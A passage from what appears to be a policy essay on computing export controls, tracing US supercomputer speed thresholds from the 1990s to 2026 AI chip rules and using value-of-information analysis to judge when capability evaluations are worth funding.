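| 46,000–76,000 | Three-dimensional modelling and shock physics for nuclear weapons |
| Above 120,000 | Processing signals from several lines of towed underwater sensors |

The table is much closer to task performance than a bare speed rating, but it lists the speeds that American programmes used. These show that a machine of a certain speed is enough for a task. The premise requires the stronger claim that people cannot do the task properly on a slower machine.

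The difference can be large. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the lowest figure in the table, and that physicists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. A team that is willing to wait longer for each result, or to accept a cruder model, can often use a less powerful computer. For some tasks, the real *m* was probably well below the listed figure, and a threshold based on the table would have been too high to stop a laboratory that was willing to wait.

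### Whether a control could hold

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart concluded in 1995 that American computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available around the world for governments to control. They expected the same to be true of machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. They also found that many American national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above.

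By 1997, *c* would be 7,000 MTOPS, and the next group of tasks in the table starts at 8,000, so a threshold meant to last beyond 1997 had to fall between the two. The aircraft, sensor and radar work in the table's first row, at 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, was already becoming impossible to control.

The argument for the lower limit was mostly about the cost of keeping track of machines. Goodman and colleagues said controllability depends on how hard the machines are to control and how much government and industry are willing to pay to control them. They listed six factors that affect it: a machine's power, how easily its owner can upgrade it, its physical size, how many the manufacturer has sold, whether it sold them directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. They reasoned that a model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on open sale, since by then the first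 buyers are replacing their machines and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones have gone. They thought that trying to control anything below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective, damage the credibility of export controls in general, and burden an important industry.

Two technical trends strengthened their case. Owners could increasingly speed up a machine by adding processors without the manufacturer's help or knowledge, so a computer might leave the United States below the threshold and later exceed it. Owners could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster to work on one problem. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so 18 of them had a combined rating of more than 7,000. However, a cluster does not perform every task as well as a single machine with the same total rating.

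### What the auditors found missing

In January 1996 the US government relaxed the controls, largely on the basis of the 1995 study. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier, which covered Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, needed no licence at any speed. The second tier, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. The third, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or weapons programmes. Exports to the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, stayed almost entirely prohibited.

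Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a customer was civilian. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. In the same period, 17 American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 at a senator's request and criticised the evidence for both ends of the range. On controllability, it found that the Stanford researchers had offered no data or analysis for the levels they named. They said that the cost of tracking machines was no longer tolerable but never estimated it. They also said that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, which is too vague to be of much use. In the 21 months after the rules changed, American companies exported 329 machines faster than 7,000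 MTOPS, which by the researchers' criterion might or might not have been controllable. Officials also could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on had described everything below 4,000 as beyond control.

The more serious gap was that the Stanford team did not assess what countries of concern could do with high-performance computers, although the Commerce and Defense Departments had asked it to. Its principal author explained that the US government did not systematically collect the data needed. The study recommended gathering the data and doing the analysis, but the government changed the rules without waiting for either. A former Defense Department official told the auditors that the department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had assigned it one.

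Yet scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered some information on how other countries could use these computers to design nuclear weapons, and to improve them without test explosions. The Commerce Department acknowledged that policymakers had not used that information. In December 1997 a House committee told the Energy Department to study the question, and the department finished the study in June 1998, two and a half years after the government had relaxed the controls.

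The Energy Department found that how much a country could gain from more powerful computers depended on how complex a weapon it was building and, even more, on how much good data it had from past tests. China had the most to gain, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear testing. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their own tests in May 1998. A country just starting out could probably build only simple weapons, for which a personal computer would be enough. The 1996 rules put China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the same tier, under the same limits.

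The study took about six months after someone asked for it, so the government could almost certainly have had most of the findings before it changed the rules, though the part about India and Pakistan would have gone out of date in May 1998. It is less clear whether earlier findings would have changed the rules. That is a question about the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A country-by-country analysis might have led officials to set a lower limit for China than for Russia. But the speeds that mattered to India and Pakistan were at or below the level that the Stanford team thought nobody could control. If the team was right, knowing more about the Indian programme would not have produced a workable limit.

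The Defense Department defended the decision by saying that the Stanford study was one of many sources and that the department had "considered" the security risks, but it gave the auditors no documents to show how. The Commerce Department called the old policy a relic of the Cold War. It argued that weapons makers could do much of their work on slower machines that nobody could control, and that a fast computer alone does not improve a country's military industry. When the auditors asked for the research behind these claims, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study.

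The two sides also disagreed about how available the machines were. GAO found that American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, that Japan and Germany had similar export controls, and that China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of machines at around 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. (China had announced one at 13,000, which American officials could not confirm.) GAO took this as evidence that buyers in those countries could not easily get fast computers from foreign makers. But the Stanford argument was mainly about American machines leaking through resale, and GAO's own findings support it. One manufacturer used several resellers but reported only one to the government. Another recorded the end use of several computers as "resale". Inspectors could confirm that a computer was on site but not what its owner was doing with it, and China had allowed no such visits before reportedly agreeing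 to them in June 1998.

The Stanford team was probably right about the direction but had weak grounds for its dates. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a 7,000 MTOPS limit would have applied to ordinary office equipment. But that was seven years after the date the study gave for losing control, and some of the difficulty may have been avoidable. In 1998 the Stanford team itself discussed rating each machine at the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it, which would have dealt with secret upgrades. GAO argued that no one can call a product uncontrollable without data on its sales, an estimate of what enforcement would cost, and a comparison with alternatives like this one.

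### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The government raised the threshold repeatedly, both before and after 1996. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. According to Johnston, by 1993 workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) had become fast enough to require one. Their makers lobbied for relief, and that autumn the Clinton administration announced a new limit of 2,000. Japan objected and would accept no more than 1,500, which the United States also adopted in 1994.

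| Set or announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Sales covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers: 2,000) | Third tier, including China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers: 6,500) | Third tier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian buyers) | Third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier |
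| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier |

Over these ten years the threshold rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. The 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS was below the speeds needed for every military task in the table except those in the first row. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 was above the speeds needed to simulate nuclear blasts, and the limit of 85,000 five months later was above those needed for three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons. By 2002 the limit was higher than the speed at which the last row of the table begins. The government could still block the sale of any computer, however slow, if the buyer wanted it for a weapons programme, but the speed limit no longer restricted computers fast enough for most of the tasks that had justified it.

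Officials seem to have been following the market. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS. GAO told Congress in *Export Controls* (2000) that the executive branch still had not stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance, or how countries of military concern could benefit from the machines. The executive branch justified the increases by calling the machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that neither law nor regulation defined.

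Following the market is defensible if *c* has risen, since a limit below *c* achieves nothing. But the government should then check whether any important task remains above the new limit. If none does, there is no longer a case for a speed limit. The 1998 Stanford study came close to this conclusion. It found that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before, and that it was getting harder to find applications that strongly satisfied all three premises. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but he kept them because a 1997 law required them.

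By then MTOPS was under attack too. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe three reports from 2000 and 2001 that called for abandoning it, by GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. GAO objected that the measure depended on the processor's clock rate and left out how fast a computer fetches data from memory and how its parts connect, which often matter more. The think tank thought that no single number could describe a system of linked machines, and wanted to end the controls altogether. Defenders replied that MTOPS at least gave officials and companies a common scale, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

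In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, adopted a replacement measure called adjusted peak performance. It is the number of additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on numbers at least 64 bits long, expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Physicists commonly use numbers of this length in simulations, so the new measure suited weapons modelling somewhat better. But it was still a theoretical speed, and the change added no information about what other countries could do with the machines.

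### Chip controls in 2026

The United States now applies its strictest computing controls to the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the computing-infrastructure company Introl, lists the Nvidia H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

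This suits AI better than adjusted peak performance would, because that measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers do much of their computing with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so it would miss most of what makes these chips useful to them.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the Commerce Department's default refusal of applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Critics had said that MTOPS left out memory bandwidth, among other things.

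The bureau explains these limits by referring to products. It describes the eligible chips as the H200 "and its equivalents", along with less advanced ones, and names AMD's MI325X as another example. By Introl's figures, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, just under the limit of 21,000. In this explanation, the bureau doesn't name any task that a buyer could do with a chip above that limit but not with one below it.

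This omission may matter less than it seems, because the bureau's stated aim is partly comparative. It wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and to prevent sales to China from using up factory capacity that American customers need. Exporters must therefore certify that they will sell at most half as much to China and Macau as they have shipped to customers in the United States, and that no American order will be delayed. For a decision about relative advantage, the number of chips and the state of competing products may matter more than any particular task. But if the aim is also to prevent specific military uses, as in the 1990s, someone still has to say which chips those uses require and how many.

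The bureau's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and goes further towards naming tasks. It covers chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The bureau is worried that such companies could train and run AI models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and sabotage, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the bureau says they do not pose the same threat. This exemption depends on how the buyer uses the chips, which cannot be determined from their speed.

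A "significant" volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. The total can be at one data centre or across several that their operators have linked to work as one, so the rule deals directly with clustering, which caused so much trouble for MTOPS. The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after buying the chips. In the 1990s, manufacturers and officials often lost track of computers at this stage.

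The rule also closes a gap unrelated to chip speed, which more careful testing of chips would not have revealed. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could therefore legally rent time on one in another country. This gap belongs under the question of whether a control can hold, and officials could have seen it by asking how a buyer might use a chip without owning it.

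The link between the measure and the tasks is longer than it was for supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues could ask what speed of machine an engineer used to design a submarine. For AI, the computing power first goes into training or running a model, and the model then does the task, well or badly. The bureau describes its limit as aimed at a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models, which covers the first of these steps but leaves open how well such a model would do at, say, espionage. TPP is also a rate, so a customer just below 12 million can do twice as much computing by renting the chips for twice as long. (Rules that count the total computation used to train a model avoid this problem but have others.)

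Under the January rule, independent American laboratories must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. They check that the chips' processing performance, memory and connections match the exporter's application. This helps enforcement by catching chips that are faster than their seller claims. But it is a test of the product, like a Commerce official confirming a computer's MTOPS rating in 1996. To fill the entry the government left blank then, an evaluator would have to find out what a particular Chinese developer could do with 760 H200s that it cannot do with the chips it already has.

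## Estimating what an early evaluation is worth

Finding out what a particular developer could do with 760 H200s would cost money, and officials would want to estimate beforehand whether the answer was worth the price. Decision theorists estimate the value of information as the difference between how well a decision is likely to turn out with it and without it. This value depends on the decision, so the same test can be worth a lot to one official and nothing to another.

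Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the mathematics for business problems such as whether to accept a batch of parts. Their method needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible facts, a probability for each fact, and the gain or loss from each action under each fact. Write *L*(*a*, *θ*) for the loss from action *a* when the fact is *θ*. Someone who has to act without learning more should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Someone with perfect information learns the fact first and then chooses. So

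value of perfect information = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *θ*)]

where E means the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. The two terms differ only in whether the choice comes before or after the learning.

A real test gives a result *z* that is only partly reliable. The decision-maker uses it to update the probabilities, and then picks the best action for that result:

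value of a test = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *θ*)] − E over *z* of {min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *θ*) | *z*]}

The expected value of a test's information minus the test's cost is what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. Before the cost is subtracted, the value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information.

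### A worked example

Suppose a government must either allow or restrict a technology. Restricting it costs $30 million and prevents all the harm. Allowing it costs nothing if the technology is safe, but $100 million if it can do a certain dangerous task. Officials estimate a 20% chance that it can.

Without a test, allowing the technology has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than the loss of 30 from restricting it, so the government should allow it. With perfect information, the government would restrict the technology only in the dangerous case, and its expected loss would be 0.2 × 30 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14. No evaluation can be worth more than this, so officials can turn down any that costs more than 14 without asking how good it is.

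Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous technologies and clears 90% of safe ones. It gives a positive result in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of cases.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of danger, given the result | Expected loss if allowed | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24% | 67% | 67 | Restrict, at a cost of 30 |
| Negative | 76% | 5.3% | 5.3 | Allow |

The expected loss with the test is 0.24 × 30 + 0.76 × 5.3, or 11.2. The test cuts the expected loss by 8.8, so it is worth buying at any price below that.

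A test half as good as perfect information can be worth much less than half as much, and a modest improvement in the test can add a lot to its value. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) gives the example of an oil company considering a well that it expects to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value costs $2 million, about half that amount. If the company cares only about its average return, Bickel's formula values the survey at only about $0.83 million, less than half its price. Raising the correlation by a quarter, to 0.625, raises the survey's value by about 80%, to $1.5 million.

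### When no result would change the decision

If the government would do the same thing after every possible result, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate it is. In the worked example, whether a result could change what the government does depends on how likely officials think danger is before they test.

| Chance of danger before testing | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
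|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10% | Allow | 7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | Allow | 14 | 8.8 |
| 30% | Either | 21 | 14.7 |
| 50% | Restrict | 15 | 6.5 |
| 70% | Restrict | 9 | 0 |

Restricting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 30%, since 0.3 × 100 = 30. If officials start at 2%, a positive result raises their estimate only to about 14%, so they should still allow the technology. If they start at 70%, a negative result lowers it only to about 34%, so they should still restrict. Writing *p* for the starting probability, a positive result can change the decision only if

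0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) > 0.3

which means *p* must be above about 5%. The same calculation for a negative result gives an upper limit of about 66%. Between these limits, the value of the test is 59*p* − 3 up to 30%, and 27 − 41*p* after that.

The test is worth most at 30%, where the two actions tie. Bickel reviews proofs of similar results for a broader class of choices between two actions. The test's value depends on how unsure officials are about what to do, so it peaks at the tie rather than at 50%, where they are least sure of the facts. Great uncertainty about a technology is therefore a weak argument for studying it unless the uncertainty also affects the choice.

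A test can also be worthless because the people who receive the results cannot or will not act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves this for a company that evaluates an AI system already in use. If the company has no engineers free to repair faults, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no value. More repair capacity does not always make evaluation more valuable. If repairs were free and unlimited, engineers would repair everything regardless of the findings. Findings help when the company has to choose, for example when it can repair only one of two faults and needs to know which is worse.

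The same reasoning applies to governments. The defence secretary's demands settled the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, so better seismometers had no value for choosing it. They had a good deal of value later, when Washington had to decide whether to accuse Moscow of breaking the limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an AI evaluation is valuable only if its findings influence deployment and safeguards. Before paying for a test, officials can write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, they should spend the money on something else.

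### Two estimates from climate research

Nordhaus and Popp (1996), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated the value of learning about climate change sooner. They used the PRICE model, which adds probabilities to earlier models of the economics of global warming. They tried five approaches, valuing knowledge of all the uncertain quantities together and of individual ones, and found that settling the uncertainty a year earlier was worth $1.5 to $2 billion. The abstract of the version published in 1997 gives $1 to $2 billion.

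They estimate that knowing only the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions would supply 75% of the total value. In the worked example, these correspond to the loss of 100 and the restriction cost of 30, and a test of task performance measures neither. A government considering such a test should therefore ask whether it would learn more from an economic analysis of those two quantities.

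Suppose restricting the technology costs either 10 or 50, with equal odds. The average is still 30, so without more information the government still allows the technology and expects to lose 20. If an economist could find out the true cost, the government would restrict at 10 and allow at 50, for an average loss of 15. Without a test of the technology, the economist's answer is therefore worth 5. But if the government has already bought the test, the economist's answer adds nothing, because restricting after a positive result and allowing after a negative one is the best policy at either cost. The values of two pieces of information generally can't be added, as Bickel also notes, so an agency that values each study separately may pay twice for the same improvement.

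A later estimate is far larger. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, valued a proposed satellite system that would measure the rate of warming more accurately than existing satellites. In their model, the world continues with business as usual until a satellite system shows, with 95% confidence, that temperatures are rising by at least 0.2°C per decade. Governments then switch to whichever of several emissions paths has the highest expected net benefits. The new satellites would reach this level of confidence sooner, which the researchers valued at $16.7 trillion with a discount rate of 2.5% a year, $9 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%.

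The choice of discount rate alone changes the answer almost sixteenfold, though even the lowest figure is many times what the satellites would cost. A bigger concern is the assumption that governments do nothing new until the satellites provide a signal. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare acting on a result with the best action available without it, which in this case might be to cut emissions immediately. In the worked example, at a 50% chance of danger, the best action without a test is to restrict, and the test is worth 6.5. If the government would otherwise wrongly allow the technology, the test appears to be worth 26.5, but restricting now would gain 20 of that without a test. The larger figure may be the better forecast if the government won't act without proof, but it is still a poor reason to prefer a test to a change of policy.

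### Guessed probabilities and break-even analysis

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the 20% figure. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that in most applied problems such judgements rest on "very substantial objective evidence", and that decisions without explicit probabilities are essentially arbitrary. The first claim is plausible for a factory that has inspected thousands of batches, but much less so for a technology that nobody has used. Collingridge thought that people choosing among new technologies can't assign such probabilities at all.

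However, the decision often doesn't require a precise figure. In break-even analysis, the analyst finds the value of the unknown at which two choices come out equal, then judges whether the true value is probably above or below it. If the test in the example costs 5, it is worth buying when the chance of danger is between about 14% and 54%. Officials who can't choose between 20% and 40% don't need to settle the question, because they should buy the test in either case. The analyst can do the same for the size of the loss. With the chance of danger at 20%, the test is worth its price of 5 if the loss is between about 76 and 445.

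The government can also estimate the test's value when experts disagree. If half of them say 5% and half say 35%, and the government trusts both groups equally, it can use the average of 20%, because expected losses in this example depend only on the average. The test can therefore be worth buying even though the experts who say 5% would consider it worthless.

Analysts often check only the best and worst cases. This is risky because the value of information tends to be highest in the middle of the range, so they should also calculate it there. Suppose the optimistic case is a 10% chance of losing 60 and the pessimistic case is a 40% chance of losing 200. In the optimistic case the test is worth nothing, because the government should allow the technology whatever the result. In the pessimistic case it is worth only 2.6, because allowing the technology after a negative result still has an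 expected loss of about 26, not far below the 30 that restricting it costs. An analyst who looked only at these two cases would reject the test at a price of 5, even though it is worth 8.8 in the central case.

A range of plausible values doesn't give an answer if it falls on both sides of a break-even point and nobody will say which side is likelier. It does show which number people should be arguing about, and sometimes that number is cheaper to investigate than the technology.

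### Very large losses

Some people think AI could cause losses too large for any figure to capture. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that near-existential risk and uncertain costs make proposed AI rules hard to assess with standard cost-benefit analysis. They suggest other tools, including break-even analysis, and think policymakers should err on the side of caution while staying ready to revisit decisions as evidence arrives.

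In the worked example, the value of testing has a ceiling, however large the possible loss. Once the loss is above 150, the government should restrict the technology if it has no test, so the only benefit of information is to avoid restricting something safe. Even perfect information is then worth at most 0.8 × 30 = 24.

The imperfect test is worth nothing if the loss is 1,000, because a negative result still leaves a 5.3% chance of danger and an expected loss of about 53, so the government should restrict anyway. The test would have to catch at least 89% of dangerous technologies, instead of 80%, to be worth anything. If the loss is infinite, any test that ever misses a dangerous technology is worthless, because no negative result could justify allowing the technology. People who describe the possible harm as unlimited are therefore arguing for restriction, or for a much more sensitive test,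 and against relying on the kind of test that usually exists.

This conclusion depends on the restriction working. If some of the harm gets through, a very large loss counts against both actions, and it may be more useful to study how well the restriction works. An infinite loss would then make the two actions impossible to compare, but even a very rough finite estimate allows a comparison.

### Results that serve several decisions

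The formulas give the value of a test for one decision, but several groups often use the same test results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether an AI system is safe to deploy, while other organisations use them to decide whether it can take over particular tasks. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes evidence on whether a system may operate from evidence on whether it deserves further investment.

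When a test informs several separate decisions, its value for each one adds to the total, which can justify a test that no single user would buy. Suppose the test in the example costs 20 to develop and 2 per run. For one decision, it is worth 8.8 and costs 22. For three similar decisions about three technologies, it is worth 26.4, slightly more than its cost of 26. This is a good reason for a government to fund test methods that individual companies or agencies would not.

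The argument is easy to abuse, because almost any study might inform some future policy. A reasonable rule is to count a decision only if somebody can name it, say who will make it, and say what result would change that person's mind. Some studies do turn out to have uses that nobody foresaw, but every proposal could be said to have such uses, so they don't help anyone tell a good proposal from a bad one.

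### The interests of the people who estimate and test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used value of information to compare ways of testing chemicals. Fewer than a quarter of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce and the environment have the traditional data regulators use to judge risks to human health. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a two-year rodent study with a new method that measures changes in gene activity in animals after five days of exposure. Both estimate a daily dose unlikely to cause harm. The quick method is cheaper but presumably less certain. The agency ran the comparison over ranges of exposure, health effects, control costs and population, and the quick method was the better choice in most scenarios, largely because it allowed an earlier decision.

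The office that did this analysis had also developed the quick method, but it sent the study to outside scientists, whose review appears in EPA (2024), and published its assumptions. Comparing two tests shows which is better, but not whether either is worth its cost. EPA (2023) defines a separate measure for that, the expected net benefit, which is the value of the information minus the cost of delay and the cost of testing. If this is negative even for the better test, it is better to run neither.

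Simon, Ryman and Becker conclude that the same kind of analysis strongly supports a different approach, the "threshold of toxicological concern", under which regulators treat exposures below a set level as negligible without testing each chemical. Their commentary, *Value of information case study*, lists the American Chemistry Council as a collaborating organisation. Neither analysis need be wrong, but such an estimate has many adjustable inputs, so a government should be wary of one from anybody who gains from the answer, unless others can change the inputs and rerun it.

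Interests can also affect the test itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information. Suppose the developer in the worked example can run the test up to ten times and show the government only a pass, and that each run errs independently. A dangerous technology then has an 89% chance of passing at least once, and the value of the test falls from 8.8 to about 1.5. If the developer had to report all ten results, the government could combine them, and the testing would be worth nearly 14, the value of perfect information.

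## Choosing between evaluating now and analysing later

A test that is worth running today may be more worthwhile next year. Later analysis usually costs less because other people have already built instruments and gathered data, and researchers can study the product people use instead of a prototype. But the results may come after some of the harm has occurred, after the technology has become entrenched, or too late to set up a control that takes years to prepare.

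### A two-period example

The technology in the worked example has a 20% chance of doing $100 million of harm, and restricting it costs $30 million. With the imperfect test, the government's expected loss is $11.2 million. If the test costs $3 million, the total is $14.2 million, compared with $20 million for allowing the technology without testing it.

Suppose the government can instead wait and pay 1 for an analysis that gives a perfect answer. If the technology is dangerous, a quarter of the harm has occurred by then, and preventing the rest costs *c*. The expected total is

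1 + 0.2 × (25 + *c*) = 6 + 0.2*c*

If restriction still costs 30, deferring costs 12 and is the better choice. If the cost of restriction has doubled to 60, deferring costs 18 and the government should test now. The two options cost the same at *c* = 41, so early testing is better only if entrenchment raises the cost of restriction by more than a third.

The government can also do both. It tests now, restricts the technology if the result is positive, and otherwise pays 1 to check again later. The early test clears the technology in 76% of cases, including 4% in which it is dangerous, so the expected total is

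3 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.76 × 1 + 0.04 × (25 + *c*) = 11.96 + 0.04*c*

| Cost of restricting later (*c*) | Defer | Test now only | Test now and recheck if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | **12.0** | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| 41 | 14.2 | 14.2 | **13.6** |
| 50 | 16.0 | 14.2 | **14.0** |
| 60 | 18.0 | **14.2** | 14.4 |

Testing and rechecking is best when *c* is between about 37 and 56. Above 56, the recheck costs more than it saves because acting on a late discovery is so expensive. Above 70, deferring is worse than never studying the technology.

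### Results that go out of date

These totals assume that the early result still holds when the government uses it. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a new version of the technology makes the result void, and that officials know when this has happened. They then ignore the result and allow the technology, with an expected loss of 20. The total for testing now becomes

3 + 11.2(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 14.2 + 8.8*q*

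This is less than 20 only while *q* is below about 0.66. If there is a 10% chance each month that a new version appears, *q* reaches that level after about ten months, so officials shouldn't buy the test more than ten months before they need it. Obsolescence also makes deferring more attractive. When *q* is one half, testing now is the better choice only if the cost of restricting later reaches 63, instead of 41.

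A test is less valuable if officials can't recognise a void result. In that case, if void results are positive as often as valid ones but carry no information, the test is worth running only while *q* is below about 0.52. Testers can therefore make a result more valuable by recording which version they tested and under what conditions.

Suppose 2 of the 3 goes to developing a test method that also works on new versions, and 1 goes to running it. If a new version appears and there is time to run the test again, the total is at most 15.2, even if the first result is certain to become void. So rapid change is a strong argument against producing a single set of results early, but a much weaker one against developing a method early.

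Early analysis can also become redundant because somebody does it better later. For this reason, some people would leave difficult questions about AI strategy to future AI systems. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a question with a 50% chance of receiving more than 100 times as much work later and a 50% chance of receiving almost no more. The possibility of the later work only about halves the value of working on the question now, so early work can still be worthwhile if its value would otherwise be large.

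### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more general account of the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. The owner can build now or later, but can't restore the land after building, and will know more about the benefits of each choice if they wait.

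Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the comparison. Write *B*(1, *θ*) for the future benefit if the land is built on and *B*(0, *θ*) if it is not, where *θ* is the unknown fact. An owner who has left the land alone can learn *θ* and then choose. The option value is

E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

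This is the value of perfect information again, written with gains instead of losses. It is never negative, but an owner can get it only before building.

Suppose leaving the land alone is worth 0 in the future, and building on it is worth either 50 or −30, with equal odds. An owner who had to decide the future use today would build, for an expected gain of 10. An owner who waits builds only in the good case, for an expected gain of 25. The option value is the difference, 15, so the owner should wait unless building now would earn more than 15 in the meantime.

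Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to build a factory. The company can't recover the money once it has built, so it may be worth postponing an investment that looks profitable today until it knows what price its product will fetch. Fisher argues that this option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, finds that they are related but different. The environmental version is the value of learning for someone who has preserved the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it. If building at once would earn 5 in the first period, the environmental option value in the example is still 15, but the net gain from waiting is only 10. A government should use the net figure because it subtracts what is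 lost by waiting.

Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A government that puts off both the rule and the research gets no option value unless someone else does the research.

Early testing usually leaves later decisions open, because a test doesn't commit anyone to using the technology. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, makes this point about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and running a small pilot more valuable, but it doesn't make full deployment more valuable. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari works for a venture capital firm and the model is about profits, but the distinction between testing and committing also applies to governments.

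### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

People often argue for acting early because some harm can't be undone, but rules can be hard to undo too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. Pollution that stays in the air or water for decades is a reason to act now. But a power company can't recover the money it spent on equipment to clean its smoke if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, which is a reason to wait.

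Pindyck gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and prevents damage with an expected value of $2.5 billion. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt it. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton of pollution does half as much damage as it now expects, or one and a half times as much, with equal odds. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government pays later or not at all, but allows an expected $1.243 billion of extra damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, though small changes to the assumptions reverse this.

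| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| The government can reverse the policy and recover 90% of its cost | Act now | $98 million |
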